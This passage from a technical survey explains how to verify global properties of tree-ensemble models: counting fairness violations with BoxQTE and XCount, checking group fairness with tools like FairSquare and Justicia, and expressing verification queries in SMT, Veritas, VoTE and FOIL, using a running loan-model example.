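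Boosted trees are more complicated because an attack can change each tree's output by a different amount. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, showed that the check still takes polynomial time if the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can then choose the worst reachable leaf in every tree independently, so adding up these leaf values gives the exact result. If the limit applies to a combined measure such as the sum of all changes, the attacker has to divide the allowed change among trees that differ in how much change they need and how much it affects their output, and the problem is NP-hard again. Like the dynamic programming method for stumps, their algorithm for this case is pseudo-polynomial, so it is fast as long as the numbers involved are small. Their algorithms were up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing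 methods for ordinary boosted ensembles.

These guarantees do not carry over to global checks. The large-spread condition restricts only thresholds on features that different trees share. No two trees in the subset-sum model share a feature, so the model meets the condition for every k, but finding a change of decision in it is still NP-hard. In a local check, the verifier is given the original input and can calculate its score directly, whereas in a global check it must also search for an input whose score is close enough to the boundary. Keeping the thresholds apart does not make that search easier.

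## Measuring how much of the input space violates a property

Quantitative verification measures the share of inputs that violate a property, whereas a counterexample pair proves only that the property fails. Zhao and colleagues checked ten combinations of a dataset and a protected attribute, and found unfair decisions in seven. In a model of German credit risk, changing age could alter the decision for 0.04% of all possible inputs. In a model of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, it could do so for 8.2%, a share about 200 times as large. A yes-or-no check would report both models as unfair without showing this difference.

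### One model, several percentages

In the loan model, changing group alters the decision for applicants with an income of 50 or more and a debt of 20 or more. These applicants fill two of the eight regions, which make up a quarter of the domain's volume because half of the income range and half of the debt range qualify.

The two figures agree only by coincidence. If the domain allowed debts up to 100, then 80% of the debt range would lie at 20 or above, and the unfair share of the volume would rise to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, but two of the model's eight regions would still be unfair.

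The share of regions that are unfair can change even if the domain stays the same. For example, retraining might add a tree that splits debt at 25, 30 and 35, with leaf values too small to change any decision. Debt would then have five intervals instead of two, so the model would have 20 regions, 8 of them unfair.

| Version of the loan model | Share of volume | Share of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
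| Debts of up to 100 allowed | 40% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Three more thresholds on debt | 25% | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The share of real applicants with unfair inputs could be anything from 0% to 100%, so a percentage of unfair inputs is hard to interpret without knowing the measure and domain used to calculate it.

### Why counting is harder than finding

The complexity class NP contains problems of deciding whether a solution exists. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the matching problems of counting the solutions. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a count above zero shows that a solution exists.

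Counting the inputs that violate a property can be hard even when finding one is easy. For an ensemble of stumps, one simple calculation per feature gives the highest score, which shows whether the model approves anyone. But counting the approved inputs is #P-hard. In a model like the one built from subset-sum, they correspond to the selections of numbers whose sum exceeds a target, and no known algorithm counts these exactly in polynomial time for every list.

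Naik and colleagues note that programs that look for one solution to a logical formula routinely handle millions of variables, while those that count all solutions handle far fewer.

Random sampling, which the testing tool Themis uses, is an alternative that takes little computation. By a standard statistical bound, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 99% probability, however large the model is. But this estimate is too coarse to distinguish a share of 0.04% from zero. If other features may also vary within a tolerance, each sampled input needs its own search for a nearby input with a different decision.

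### How BoxQTE measures the violating volume

BoxQTE, which Zhao and colleagues presented in December 2025, calculates the share exactly if it has enough time. Like the confidence-based version of global robustness, it ignores inputs whose confidence is at or below a threshold κ. The fairness measure is

M = 1 − |X_unfair| / |X_κ|.

X_κ is the set of inputs with a confidence above κ. X_unfair contains those whose decision can change when the protected attributes change and the other features move within their tolerances. The bars stand for volume.

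With κ = 0.5 and no tolerance, M is 0.75 for the loan model. If κ is 0.6, the two regions with a score of −0.2 drop out, because their confidence is only 0.55. Only one of the remaining six regions, the one with a score of 0.8, is unfair, so M rises to 5/6, or 0.83. If κ is 0.7, no unfair region remains and M is 1.

The calculation works with pairs of regions:

1. The SMT solver Z3 finds a region A with a confidence above κ. An added constraint then excludes A, so that the next search finds a different region.
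2. For each A, Z3 looks for regions B that have the opposite decision and that some input in A can reach through a permitted change.
3. For each B, the program works out which part of A can reach it. It widens B's interval by the tolerance on each unprotected feature and keeps the overlap with A's interval.
4. The program measures the union of these parts, so an input that can reach several regions counts only once.

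Suppose debt may change by up to 2 and income must stay the same. Region A contains the applicants in group 0 with an income of 50 or more and a debt below 20, whom the model approves. Region B contains the applicants in group 1 with the same incomes and a debt of 20 or more, whom it rejects. Widening B's debt interval by 2 moves its start to 18, so the applicants in A with debts from 18 to 20, a tenth of A, also count as unfair. Adding the two regions that were already unfair gives 2.1 regions out of 8, or 26.25% of the volume.

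BoxQTE also provides anytime bounds. Let T be the volume of the whole domain, V the volume of the regions checked so far, U the violating part of V, and E the volume of the regions already excluded for low confidence. Then

(V − U) / (T − E) ≤ M ≤ (T − E − U) / (T − E).

Counting everything still unchecked as unfair gives the lower bound, and counting it all as fair gives the upper bound. For the loan model with κ = 0.6 and no tolerance, suppose BoxQTE has checked four of the eight regions, found one of them unfair, and excluded a fifth. The bounds are then 3/7 (0.43) and 6/7 (0.86). Once it has dealt with all eight regions, both bounds equal 5/6.

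The distance between the bounds is 1 − V/(T − E), which shrinks fastest when the program checks large regions first. In one run, this order reduced the distance to 0.014 after 250 seconds, compared with 0.605 without it. BoxQTE also skips regions B that could add only inputs it has already counted, and divides a search into smaller ones when it accumulates more than 100 exclusion constraints.

### BoxQTE against refinement and testing

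Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five datasets. They used 25 settings, each with a 600-second limit. They measured fairness without a tolerance in ten settings, fairness with a tolerance of 10% of each numerical feature's range in another ten, and global robustness with the same tolerance in the remaining five.

No other tool did this for tree ensembles, so the three baselines adapt a refinement method from work on neural networks. The method uses a solver to check whether a box contains any violation. If there is none, the whole box counts as fair. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in two and checks each half. Until the search ends, it gives only a lower bound on M. The baselines differ in where they cut.

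| Method | Solved without tolerance (of 10) | Solved with tolerance (of 15) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxQTE | 10 | 15 | 131 s |
| Refinement, cuts at midpoints | 5 | 0 | 495 s |
| Refinement, cuts at the model's thresholds | 9 | 0 | 228 s |
| Refinement, thresholds first, then midpoints | 6 | 0 | 499 s |

Every method solved three of the settings without a tolerance in less than 0.1 seconds. Cutting at thresholds also worked well on most of the others. It was faster than BoxQTE on three of them, including sex in the COMPAS data on reoffending, where it took 5 seconds and BoxQTE took 34.

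BoxQTE's advantage is much clearer with a tolerance, and the loan example suggests why. The affected strip starts at a debt of 18, where the model has no threshold, so cuts at thresholds cannot separate the strip from the fair part of the region.

BoxQTE can also generate examples of unfair decisions. Zhao and colleagues used it to draw a million random inputs from the violating regions, and compared it with four testing tools that ran for an hour each. For age in the German credit data, BoxQTE produced 999,987 distinct examples in 32 seconds, while the best testing tool found 1,930. The comparison favours BoxQTE because it analyses the trees themselves, while the testing tools use only the model's predictions. Once BoxQTE has found the violating regions, extra examples take almost no time to generate, so the count depends mainly on the chosen sample size.

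The models in these tests were fairly small. The amount of computation grows with the number of pairs of regions. Zhao and colleagues name scalability as an important direction for future work.

### How XCount counts regions

XCount, which Naik and colleagues presented at the CAV conference in 2026, counts cells in the grid formed by all the model's thresholds. The user chooses the sensitive features, a number of steps d and a gap G. A cell counts as sensitive if there is another cell that

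- lies between the same thresholds on all other features,
- is at most d thresholds away on the sensitive features, and
- has a score that differs by more than G.

The last condition concerns the score rather than the decision. Changing group in the loan model always shifts the score by 1, so all eight cells are sensitive at a gap of 0.9 and none are at a gap of 1. Neither result identifies the two regions where group changes the decision.

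The step limit matters for features with many thresholds. Suppose a model lowers the score by 0.5 at each of six age thresholds. The oldest applicants score 3 points less than the youngest, but XCount would count no sensitive cells with d = 1 and a gap of 2.

XCount represents the trees as algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram resembles a decision tree over true-or-false variables (here, the comparisons with thresholds), but it tests the variables in a fixed order and stores identical parts only once. A program can add or subtract two diagrams directly to get another diagram. The obvious method is to add up the diagrams of all trees, subtract a second copy with different sensitive values, and count the assignments that lead to a difference above G, but for large ensembles the summed diagram takes up too much memory.

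XCount therefore handles each pair of sensitive values within d steps of each other separately. Fixing both values makes many branches unreachable, and XCount removes them. It then subtracts one version of each tree from the other before adding up the trees, as in the difference ensemble for monotonicity.

Adding the separate counts can count a cell more than once. An example is the variant of the loan model in which T2 splits income at 55 instead of 50, with income as the sensitive feature, d = 1 and a gap of 0.2. Crossing 50 changes the score by 2 at every debt, which makes eight cells sensitive. Crossing 55 lowers the score by 0.25 at debts below 20, which makes four cells sensitive. The total is 10 rather than 12 because the two cells with incomes from 50 to 55 and debts below 20, one for each group, appear in both counts.

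XCount uses sampling to correct for this overlap:

1. It keeps a random sample in which each sensitive cell found so far appears p times on average. At the start, p is 1.
2. Before it adds the cells for a new pair of values, it deletes every cell from the sample that the new pair also covers. It then draws new cells from that pair at the same rate.
3. If the sample becomes too large, it discards each entry with a probability of one half and halves p.
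4. At the end, it divides the size of the sample by p to estimate the total.

A cell that belongs to several pairs can enter the final sample only through the last of those pairs, so it is not counted twice. Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate lies within a chosen percentage of the true count with a chosen probability. For an error of 10% and a confidence of 90%, the sample never needs more than about 6,600 entries.

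They suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With an error of 10%, an estimate of 0.8% means, with 90% confidence, that the true share is below 0.9%, so the model passes. An estimate of 1.05% would not settle whether the model passes. Since XCount measures the share of cells, a developer could change this percentage by adding thresholds that hardly affect the score.

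### How far XCount scales

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets. The models had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and each problem had one sensitive feature, with d = 1. The gap was 2 for eight datasets and 0.05 for the other two, whose leaf values were much smaller. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
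| Ganak, an exact counter for logical formulas | 721 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate counter for logical formulas | 579 |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many problems as the next best method, but fewer than half of the total. Its success rate depended strongly on the number of thresholds in the model. It solved less than 50% of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest models for the ten datasets had between 712 and 4,597. When Ganak produced an exact count, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it.

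A separate test on 509 problems from the Adult income data measured the contribution of each step. XCount solved 345. A version that added up the trees before subtracting solved 197, and a version that merged the counts exactly instead of by sampling solved 289.

Naik and colleagues also used XCount to study L1 regularisation, which penalises large leaf values to discourage a model from fitting noise in its training data. They trained models on the Adult data with four penalty strengths. The number of sensitive cells tended to fall as the penalty increased, while accuracy remained close to 86%.

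A simpler model has fewer thresholds and so fewer cells, which alone could lower the count. To avoid this, Naik and colleagues computed the count for all four models on one grid containing every model's thresholds. However, their study does not rule out that the count fell because the penalty shrinks leaf values. Smaller leaf values make it harder for score differences to exceed a fixed gap of 0.5, even if the model's decisions become no fairer.

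BoxQTE and XCount were each presented as the first method of its kind for tree ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues had already used random inputs in 2022 to estimate how much of the input space a protected attribute might affect, but they did this to evaluate their fairness conditions, and the measurement was not exact. Nobody has compared BoxQTE and XCount on the same models. A comparison would need care because BoxQTE gives certain bounds on the volume, whereas XCount estimates the number of cells and can be wrong with a small probability.

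### Group fairness as a question about probabilities

Individual fairness compares a person with a counterpart who differs in a protected attribute. Group fairness compares how often a model approves people from each group. One version, demographic parity or statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(f(x) > 0 | group 0) = P(f(x) > 0 | group 1).

In practice, a verifier checks that the two rates differ by at most a small amount, or that the lower rate is at least a given fraction of the higher one. The ratio version is often called disparate impact. Equalised odds instead compares approval rates among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay the loan.

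Computing these probabilities requires a population model, which describes how common each combination of features is in each group. If every combination is equally likely, the loan model approves 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, a ratio of 0.5. If nobody with an income of 50 or more has a debt of 20 or more, and both groups have the same income distribution, the approval rates are equal. The loan model then satisfies demographic parity but still fails the individual fairness check over the whole domain.

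The reverse is also possible. Without T3, the loan model approves everyone with an income of 50 or more and ignores group. If 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have such incomes, the ratio is again 0.5.

For a tree ensemble, each approval rate is the total probability of the approved regions. The calculation doesn't involve pairs of inputs, but it must include every approved region, so it is also a counting problem.

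### What the group-fairness verifiers can handle

In *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues introduced FairSquare, which they call the first verification tool for quantifying bias in programs. It takes a decision-making program and a population model, a small program that generates random people. An earlier paper on the approach, *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), explains that a population model may be preferable to a dataset because the dataset might not be representative. The paper also suggests that a government agency could publish such a model, based on census data for example, and require organisations to test their algorithms against it.

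FairSquare uses Z3 to find boxes of inputs that lead to approval and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the approval rate. Doing the same for rejections gives an upper bound. The bounds for the two groups limit the ratio between their approval rates, and FairSquare stops when that ratio is certain to be above or below the required value.

In one example, a company uses a program that hires applicants who went to a top-five college or have enough experience relative to their college's rank. The program never uses ethnicity, but the population model assumes that members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare proves that the minority's hiring rate is less than 90% of the rate for others. If the program gives experience five times as much weight, the ratio of the two hiring rates rises above 90%.

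Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 39 problems, which combined 13 programs with three population models. The programs predicted whether a person's income was high or low. To pass, a program had to predict high incomes for women at more than 85% of the rate for men. FairSquare solved 32 problems within the time limits, including all 15 that involved decision trees. Those 15 problems used five single trees with 4 to 44 comparisons, none of which took sex as an input. All five passed when the population model treated the features as independent, but three failed under both models that included correlations.

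Sampling can replace the exact calculation. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) describes VeriFair, which samples people from the population model until it can decide with high confidence whether the requirement holds. Unlike FairSquare, it can give a wrong answer, but the user can make the probability of an error extremely small. Sampling only requires running the classifier, so it also suits large ensembles.

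A person can belong to several protected groups at once, for example by race, sex and age. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) handles these combinations with stochastic satisfiability, which uses logical formulas where some variables are random and the solver chooses the others. The solver chooses the protected attributes that give the highest or lowest approval rate, while the remaining features vary at random. This finds the most and least favoured groups without a separate calculation for every combination. Among tree models, Justicia covers single decision trees.

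*Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) presents a later tool by the same researchers. It handles correlations better but covers only linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a constant. The tool represents the correlations with a Bayesian network, a graph that records which features depend on which others. It calculates approval rates by dynamic programming, storing the probability of reaching the required sum for each list of remaining features.

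One of their examples approves an input if P + Q + R − S ≥ 2, where each letter is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". P is the protected attribute, and Q, R and S are "yes" with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. If P is 1, approval requires Q + R − S to be at least 1, which has a probability of 0.55. If P is 0, Q + R − S must be 2, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14. When the Bayesian network makes Q depend on P, the approval probabilities become 0.65 and 0.11, so ignoring the correlation would understate the difference.

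An ensemble of stumps over yes-or-no features is also a linear classifier, so this method applies to it directly. The method does not extend to deeper trees, where features can interact.

None of the tests of FairSquare, Justicia or the later tool included a random forest or a boosted ensemble of deeper trees. FairSquare accepts any program without loops, so it could in principle handle such an ensemble, but it took almost 12 minutes on the largest single tree in its tests under the most complex population model. A tool could instead enumerate regions as BoxQTE does and replace each region's volume with its probability in the population. If the features are independent within each group, that probability is the product of one probability per feature. If the features are correlated, even a single region's probability can be hard to calculate.

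## How query languages express global properties

Most tools described so far each check only one kind of property. For example, SensPB looks for changes of decision, and Vikriti looks for glitches. A lender with a different question would need a new program, unless an existing tool accepts questions as input. A query language is a notation for writing such questions.

Take the question "Among applicants with a debt of 20 or more, can group change a decision?" To write it down, a user needs:

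- a constraint on the inputs (debt of 20 or more)
- two copies of the model, one for each applicant
- links between the copies (same income, same debt)
- a comparison of the outputs (one score is positive and the other is not)
- a quantifier, which is either "there is a pair" or "for every pair"

Some questions involve different models instead of copies of one. After retraining, for example, a lender may want to know whether the new model would refuse any applicant the old one approved. The query for this applies both models to the same applicant.

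### Logical formulas

SMT formulas can express all of these parts. In their work on potential instances, Devos and colleagues translate each tree into a formula with a variable for its output. T1 becomes

(income < 50 ∧ W1 = −1) ∨ (income ≥ 50 ∧ W1 = 1),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula for the whole model joins the three trees with "and" and adds F = W1 + W2 + W3. If Loan stands for this formula and Loan′ for a copy in which every variable has a prime, the question above becomes

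Loan ∧ Loan′ ∧ income = income′ ∧ debt = debt′ ∧ debt ≥ 20 ∧ F > 0 ∧ F′ ≤ 0.

The solver searches for values that make the formula true, so the formula needs no symbol for "there is". To prove a statement about every pair, the user asks the solver for a pair that violates it.

A query can allow one feature to change without specifying which. Devos and colleagues do this by adding a true-or-false variable for each feature, which records whether the two inputs differ in that feature, and requiring exactly one of these variables to be true. They used such a query to check whether a single word could change the output by a factor of 100 in a model that predicts a YouTube video's view count from the words in its title and description. In one of the solver's examples, adding "remix" raised the prediction from 200,000 views to 30 million.

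Users can also add background knowledge, such as the rule that players take penalty kicks with their feet, not their hands. For a football model, Devos and colleagues asked whether two actions in midfield, including a backward pass, could lead to a scoring chance above 10%. The solver proved that two passes could not, but it found examples with a pass followed by a dribble.

This freedom makes the running time hard to predict. On the Adult income data, Devos and colleagues searched for pairs of people who differ only in sex, where the model gives one person a probability of low income of at least p and the other at most 1 − p. With 30 trees, the solver easily found pairs for p up to 0.8 and proved that none exist for p above 0.85. Between these values, it gave no answer within 20 minutes.

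Their program therefore deletes unreachable branches before solving each question. If the solver still runs out of time, the program splits the domain at the threshold that removes the most leaves and solves the two parts separately. For small changes to a known image of a digit, deleting branches removed about 80% of the leaves and was the most effective step. For the YouTube questions, which fixed only eight words, the full method with splitting eliminated all timeouts. Global questions usually leave more branches reachable, so they depend more on splitting.

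### Maximising a difference

Veritas uses a narrower format. A query from Devos and colleagues has the form

maximise A(x′) − B(x) subject to C(x, x′),

where A and B are tree ensembles and C contains the constraints. The table shows three queries about the loan model f.

| Question | A | B | Constraint | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the highest score? | f | 0 | none | 1.55 |
| What is the score swing of group? | f | f | same income and debt | 1 |
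| How much can retraining raise a score? | retrained f | f | x = x′ | 0.25 |

The retrained model in the last row is the variant in which T2 splits income at 55. It raises the score by 0.25 for applicants with income from 50 to 55 and debt below 20.

As the comparison with SensPB showed, queries in this format cannot directly check whether a decision changes, because both inputs in the pair with the largest difference may get the same decision.

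In principle, C could also require one score to be positive and the other negative. But Veritas has to apply C to incomplete combinations of leaves, and may reject one only if no completion satisfies C. This is easy to test when C limits income, but when C constrains the final score, an exact test amounts to solving the original problem. The search could instead use bounds on the score, and reject a combination only when they prove that no completion can reach the required score.

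### Programming a check over regions

VoTE has no fixed list of comparisons. The user writes a function, called a property checker, that receives a box of inputs and bounds on the model's outputs within it. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* specifies three possible results. For the claim that no loan score exceeds 1.6, the checker returns

- Pass if the upper bound is at most 1.6,
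- Fail if the lower bound is above 1.6,
- Unsure otherwise.

If the checker returns "Unsure", VoTE divides the box according to the leaves of another tree and calls the checker again. Once VoTE has used every tree, the output is exact. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also provide an interface for writing checkers in Python.

The paper tests this flexibility on ten requirements for ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. One requirement applies when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The system must then either repeat that advice or report that there is no conflict. A checker can test this either-or condition with ordinary program code.

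The tests used 45 boosted models with 200 trees of depth 10. All the training data satisfied the ten requirements, but VoTE found violations in the models. Four models violated the second requirement. Three other requirements each applied to only one model, and each was violated. Most checks took about a second per model, but the slowest took over ten minutes.

A checker receives only one region at a time, so two-input properties need an extra step, which can be either storing the regions and comparing them in pairs or combining two copies of the model into one larger model. For the loan model, the combined inputs are income, debt, group and group′, and the outputs are the scores for the two groups. The checker can compare the signs of these scores. The combined model has 16 regions instead of 8, and the links "same income" and "same debt" need no constraints because the copies share these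 features.

### Models with several classes

A lender might use a model that chooses the highest-scoring of three classes, such as approve, refer to a person, and reject. Many verifiers handle only two classes, so they replace a question about approval with two smaller questions, whether "approve" can score higher than "refer" and whether it can score higher than "reject".

Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) show in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that this one-versus-other method can fail. In their example, a random forest sorts people into classes 0, 1 and 2 by age, height and body mass index (BMI). The scores below are for two people aged 32 with a BMI of 20.

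| Height | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 201 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 1 |

Class 0 beats class 1 for the shorter person and beats class 2 for the taller one, so the answer to both smaller questions is "yes". But the model never predicts class 0, because class 0 can beat class 1 only at heights below 200 and class 2 only at heights of 200 or more.

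The error comes from splitting a question that contains "and". Class 0 wins only if a single input satisfies both conditions, and two separate searches may find two different inputs. A "no" to either smaller question is still reliable, because class 0 cannot win if it never beats one of its rivals. Questions with "or" can be split safely. For example, searching for each rival separately is enough to find out whether any class can beat class 0.

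Devos and colleagues measured how often this matters on seven datasets. Each problem was to determine whether a small change to a known input could lead to a particular wrong class. On the six real datasets, the one-versus-other method was inconclusive in 7% to 30% of problems for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests. A verifier that answered "yes" in every inconclusive case would be wrong in up to 16% of all problems for boosted trees and up to 21% for random forests. It would sometimes be right, although the paper's introduction calls the inconclusive results incorrect.

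Their solution is a query that compares all classes at once:

maximise f_A(x) − max f_c(x), where c ranges over all classes other than A.

If the result is positive, some input gets class A. Replacing either "max" with "min" gives three more queries.

| Outer search | Rival compared with A | A positive result proves that |
|---|---|---|
| maximise | strongest | some input gets class A |
| maximise | weakest | A beats at least one other class for some input |
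| minimise | strongest | every input gets class A |
| minimise | weakest | A is never the lowest-scoring class |

The full comparison can take longer. Boosted models have separate trees for each class, and the new query has to include all of them, while a one-versus-other question involves only two classes. For boosted models of handwritten digits, the average time rose from less than 0.01 seconds to 0.84 seconds. For random forests, which use the same trees for all classes, the new query was faster than the old method on four of the seven datasets.

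This query can also express a change of decision in a two-class model. We can take the combined loan model with the inputs income, debt, group and group′, and give it three artificial classes:

- "changed", whose score is always 0
- "first", whose score is f(income, debt, group)
- "second", whose score is −f(income, debt, group′)

"Changed" has the highest score only if the other two scores are negative, which means the model rejects the applicant in the first group and approves the one in the second. At an income of 60 and a debt of 30, with group = 1 and group′ = 0, the three scores are 0, −0.2 and −0.8. "Changed" leads by 0.2, the largest lead possible, so group can change a decision at any score margin up to 0.2, or a probability margin of about 0.05. The published experiments cover only small changes to known inputs, so they do not show how fast this global query would run.

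### Fitting planning questions into Veritas

Tree ensembles can also act as policies, which choose an action in each state of a system. In one problem that Jain and colleagues adapted from Airbus, aircraft parts arrive in one order and a factory needs them in another. The policy decides when to store parts in racks, and a state is unsafe if all racks are occupied. The verifier checks whether the policy can lead from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one.

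The number of steps has no fixed limit, so no fixed number of copies is enough. Jain and colleagues instead group the states by conditions such as "at least one rack is free". For every two groups and every action, they check whether the policy can choose that action in some state of the first group and reach the second. If no chain of steps leads from a start group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. If a chain exists but no real sequence of states could follow it, they add conditions to make the groups smaller and repeat the check.

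Each step is a multi-class query, because the policy chooses the action with the highest score. The features of the next state become additional inputs. The difficulty lies in the constraints, since the multi-class version of Veritas accepts only boxes. Besides linear conditions on whole-number features, the penalty trees described earlier can express three other kinds of condition:

- **Linear conditions on continuous features:** The trees penalise each combination of intervals in which no point satisfies the condition.
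- **Conditions joined by "or":** Each condition gets an extra input that works as a switch. The trees apply a penalty if all switches are off, or if a switch is on but its condition is false.
- **Impossible actions:** An action gets a penalty in states where the system does not allow it.

The method for continuous features could also express the tolerances in global robustness. Suppose a model splits income at 50 and 55, which gives three intervals, and two applicants' incomes may differ by at most 1. One income cannot be below 50 while the other is 55 or more, so these combinations of intervals get a penalty. All other combinations contain pairs within the tolerance. Veritas may return two incomes that are too far apart, but other incomes in the same intervals meet the tolerance and have the same scores.

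Jain and colleagues state that their translation has a solution exactly when the original query does. For continuous features, this holds for one linear condition but can fail for several. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1 and the model has no thresholds on them. The conditions y = x and y = x + 1 each have a solution, so neither is penalized, but no point satisfies both. This is another form of the one-versus-other error. The translation can have a solution when the query has none, but it never loses a real solution, so a proof that the policy is safe remains valid. Testing all the conditions together for each combination of intervals would avoid the error. Tolerances are unaffected if each one links a different pair of features.

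One benchmark required a further approximation because it involves a robot whose distance readings change non-linearly as it moves. Jain and colleagues replaced the exact readings with a range of possible ones, so a proof of safety applies to the real robot, but a reported collision may be impossible for it.

Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems. Tree policies were also usually much faster to verify than the neural networks they had learned from. In several cases, the method proved a tree policy safe, sometimes within seconds, while checking the neural network reached the 12-hour limit.

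### Logics for questions about models

FOIL (first-order interpretability logic) comes from research on explaining models. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, wanted one language for many kinds of question, much as SQL serves for questions about databases. FOIL allows "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀) in any order and has two basic statements about inputs with yes-or-no features:

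- Pos(x) means that x is a complete input and the model gives it the positive class.
- x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x has a value. An input may have blanks.

For the loan model, the features can be "income is 50 or more", "debt is 20 or more" and "group is 1". The input (1, 1, blank) then describes everyone with a high income and a high debt. The question whether group can change a decision becomes

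∃x ∃y (Match(x, y) ∧ Pos(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ ¬Pos(y)).

Match means that x and y have the same income and debt values, Full means that an input has no blanks, and ¬ means "not". Match and Full abbreviate longer formulas that use ⊆. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) satisfy the query.

Arenas and colleagues also built a prototype with a more readable syntax, in which users can write conditions such as "student.age <= 18". If the tree has no threshold at 18, the program adds one before it converts ages into yes-or-no features. In tests with trees of up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features, no query took more than 2.5 seconds.

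These tests used single decision trees. FOIL formulas are also well defined for tree ensembles, but the fast algorithms for single trees do not work on ensembles. Even evaluating ∃x Pos(x), which is true if the model approves at least one input, is NP-hard for ensembles. FOIL also refers only to decisions, so it cannot express an output range, a score swing or a margin. Arenas and colleagues suggest extending the language to count inputs and compare several models.

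Mixing the two quantifiers makes queries harder to evaluate. One FOIL query tests whether a partly specified input can be completed so that the model approves it and no change to a single feature alters the decision. This query combines "there is an input" with "for all changes", and is NP-hard even for a single tree. In the loan model, no approval is stable in this sense, because reducing the income to below 50 always leads to rejection. One kind of rejection is stable, for applicants in group 1 with low income and high debt.

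Later languages restrict or extend FOIL. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) and *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) both start from FOIL. *ExplAIner* proves that the difficulty of FOIL queries on single trees can reach every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes that starts with NP. It also shows that FOIL cannot identify the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a decision.

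ExplAIner can express this because it also compares how many blanks two inputs have. It restricts how quantifiers combine, so a program can answer any given query with a fixed number of calls to a solver for true-or-false formulas. This guarantee requires a fast way to tell whether all completions of a partial input get the same class. For a single tree, the program only has to check the leaves that remain reachable. For an ensemble, the check is hard even when every feature is blank, because the program must then determine whether the model approves everyone. So the guarantee does not cover ensembles in general, though it does apply when the number of trees is fixed and a program can merge them into one.

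### Questions that mix "there is" and "for all"

A lender whose model fails a fairness check may ask whether some simple rule separates the people it treats fairly. For example, is there a debt limit L such that group never changes a decision for applicants with a debt below L? Written out, the question is

There is a debt level L such that any two inputs with the same income and the same debt below L receive the same decision.

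A limit of 0 would satisfy this formula because it covers nobody, so the lender should also require a minimum coverage or ask for the highest limit that satisfies it.

A single search for a counterexample pair cannot answer the question, because each candidate for L needs its own proof. The loan model has only one debt threshold, 20, so the only limits worth testing are 20 and one high enough to include everyone. The higher limit fails because of the applicants with an income of 60 and a debt of 30. A limit of 20 passes, and it is the highest that does. Rules that combine several features have far more candidates, so the fairness synthesis described earlier builds these rules step by step.

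The quantifiers can also come in the opposite order, as in "for every rejected applicant, there is a debt that would get them a loan if nothing else changed." This is false for the loan model, which rejects an applicant with an income of 30 at every debt. To refute the claim, a verifier has to find one rejected applicant and prove that no debt would get them a loan.

The table compares what a language must provide for each property. "Combined" means the user first merges the copies into one larger model, as in the examples above.

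| Property | Copies of the model | Quantifiers | Comparison of outputs | Suitable languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output range | 1 | for all | score with a constant | SMT, MILP, Veritas, VoTE |
| Fixed decision on part of the domain | 1 | for all | sign of the score | SMT, MILP, Veritas, VoTE, FOIL |
| A given class is possible | 1 | there is | one class score with all others | SMT, MILP, multi-class Veritas, VoTE |
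| Monotone score | 2 | for all pairs | score with score | SMT, MILP, Veritas |
| Score swing | 2 | maximum over pairs | difference of scores | MILP, Veritas; SMT for a given limit |
| Change of decision | 2 | there is a pair | signs of both scores | SMT, MILP, pseudo-Boolean, FOIL; multi-class Veritas and VoTE (combined) |
| Global robustness with confidence | 2 | for all pairs | signs and size of one score | SMT, MILP |
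| Glitch | 3 | there are three inputs | differences between scores | SMT, MILP |
| Policy reaches an unsafe state | one per step | there is a sequence | highest-scoring action at each step | repeated multi-class Veritas queries |
| A fair rule exists | 2 | there is a rule, for all pairs | signs of both scores | SMT with both quantifiers, or repeated checks |
| Every rejected applicant has a remedy | 2 | for all inputs, there is a change | signs of both scores | SMT with both quantifiers; FOIL for yes-or-no features |
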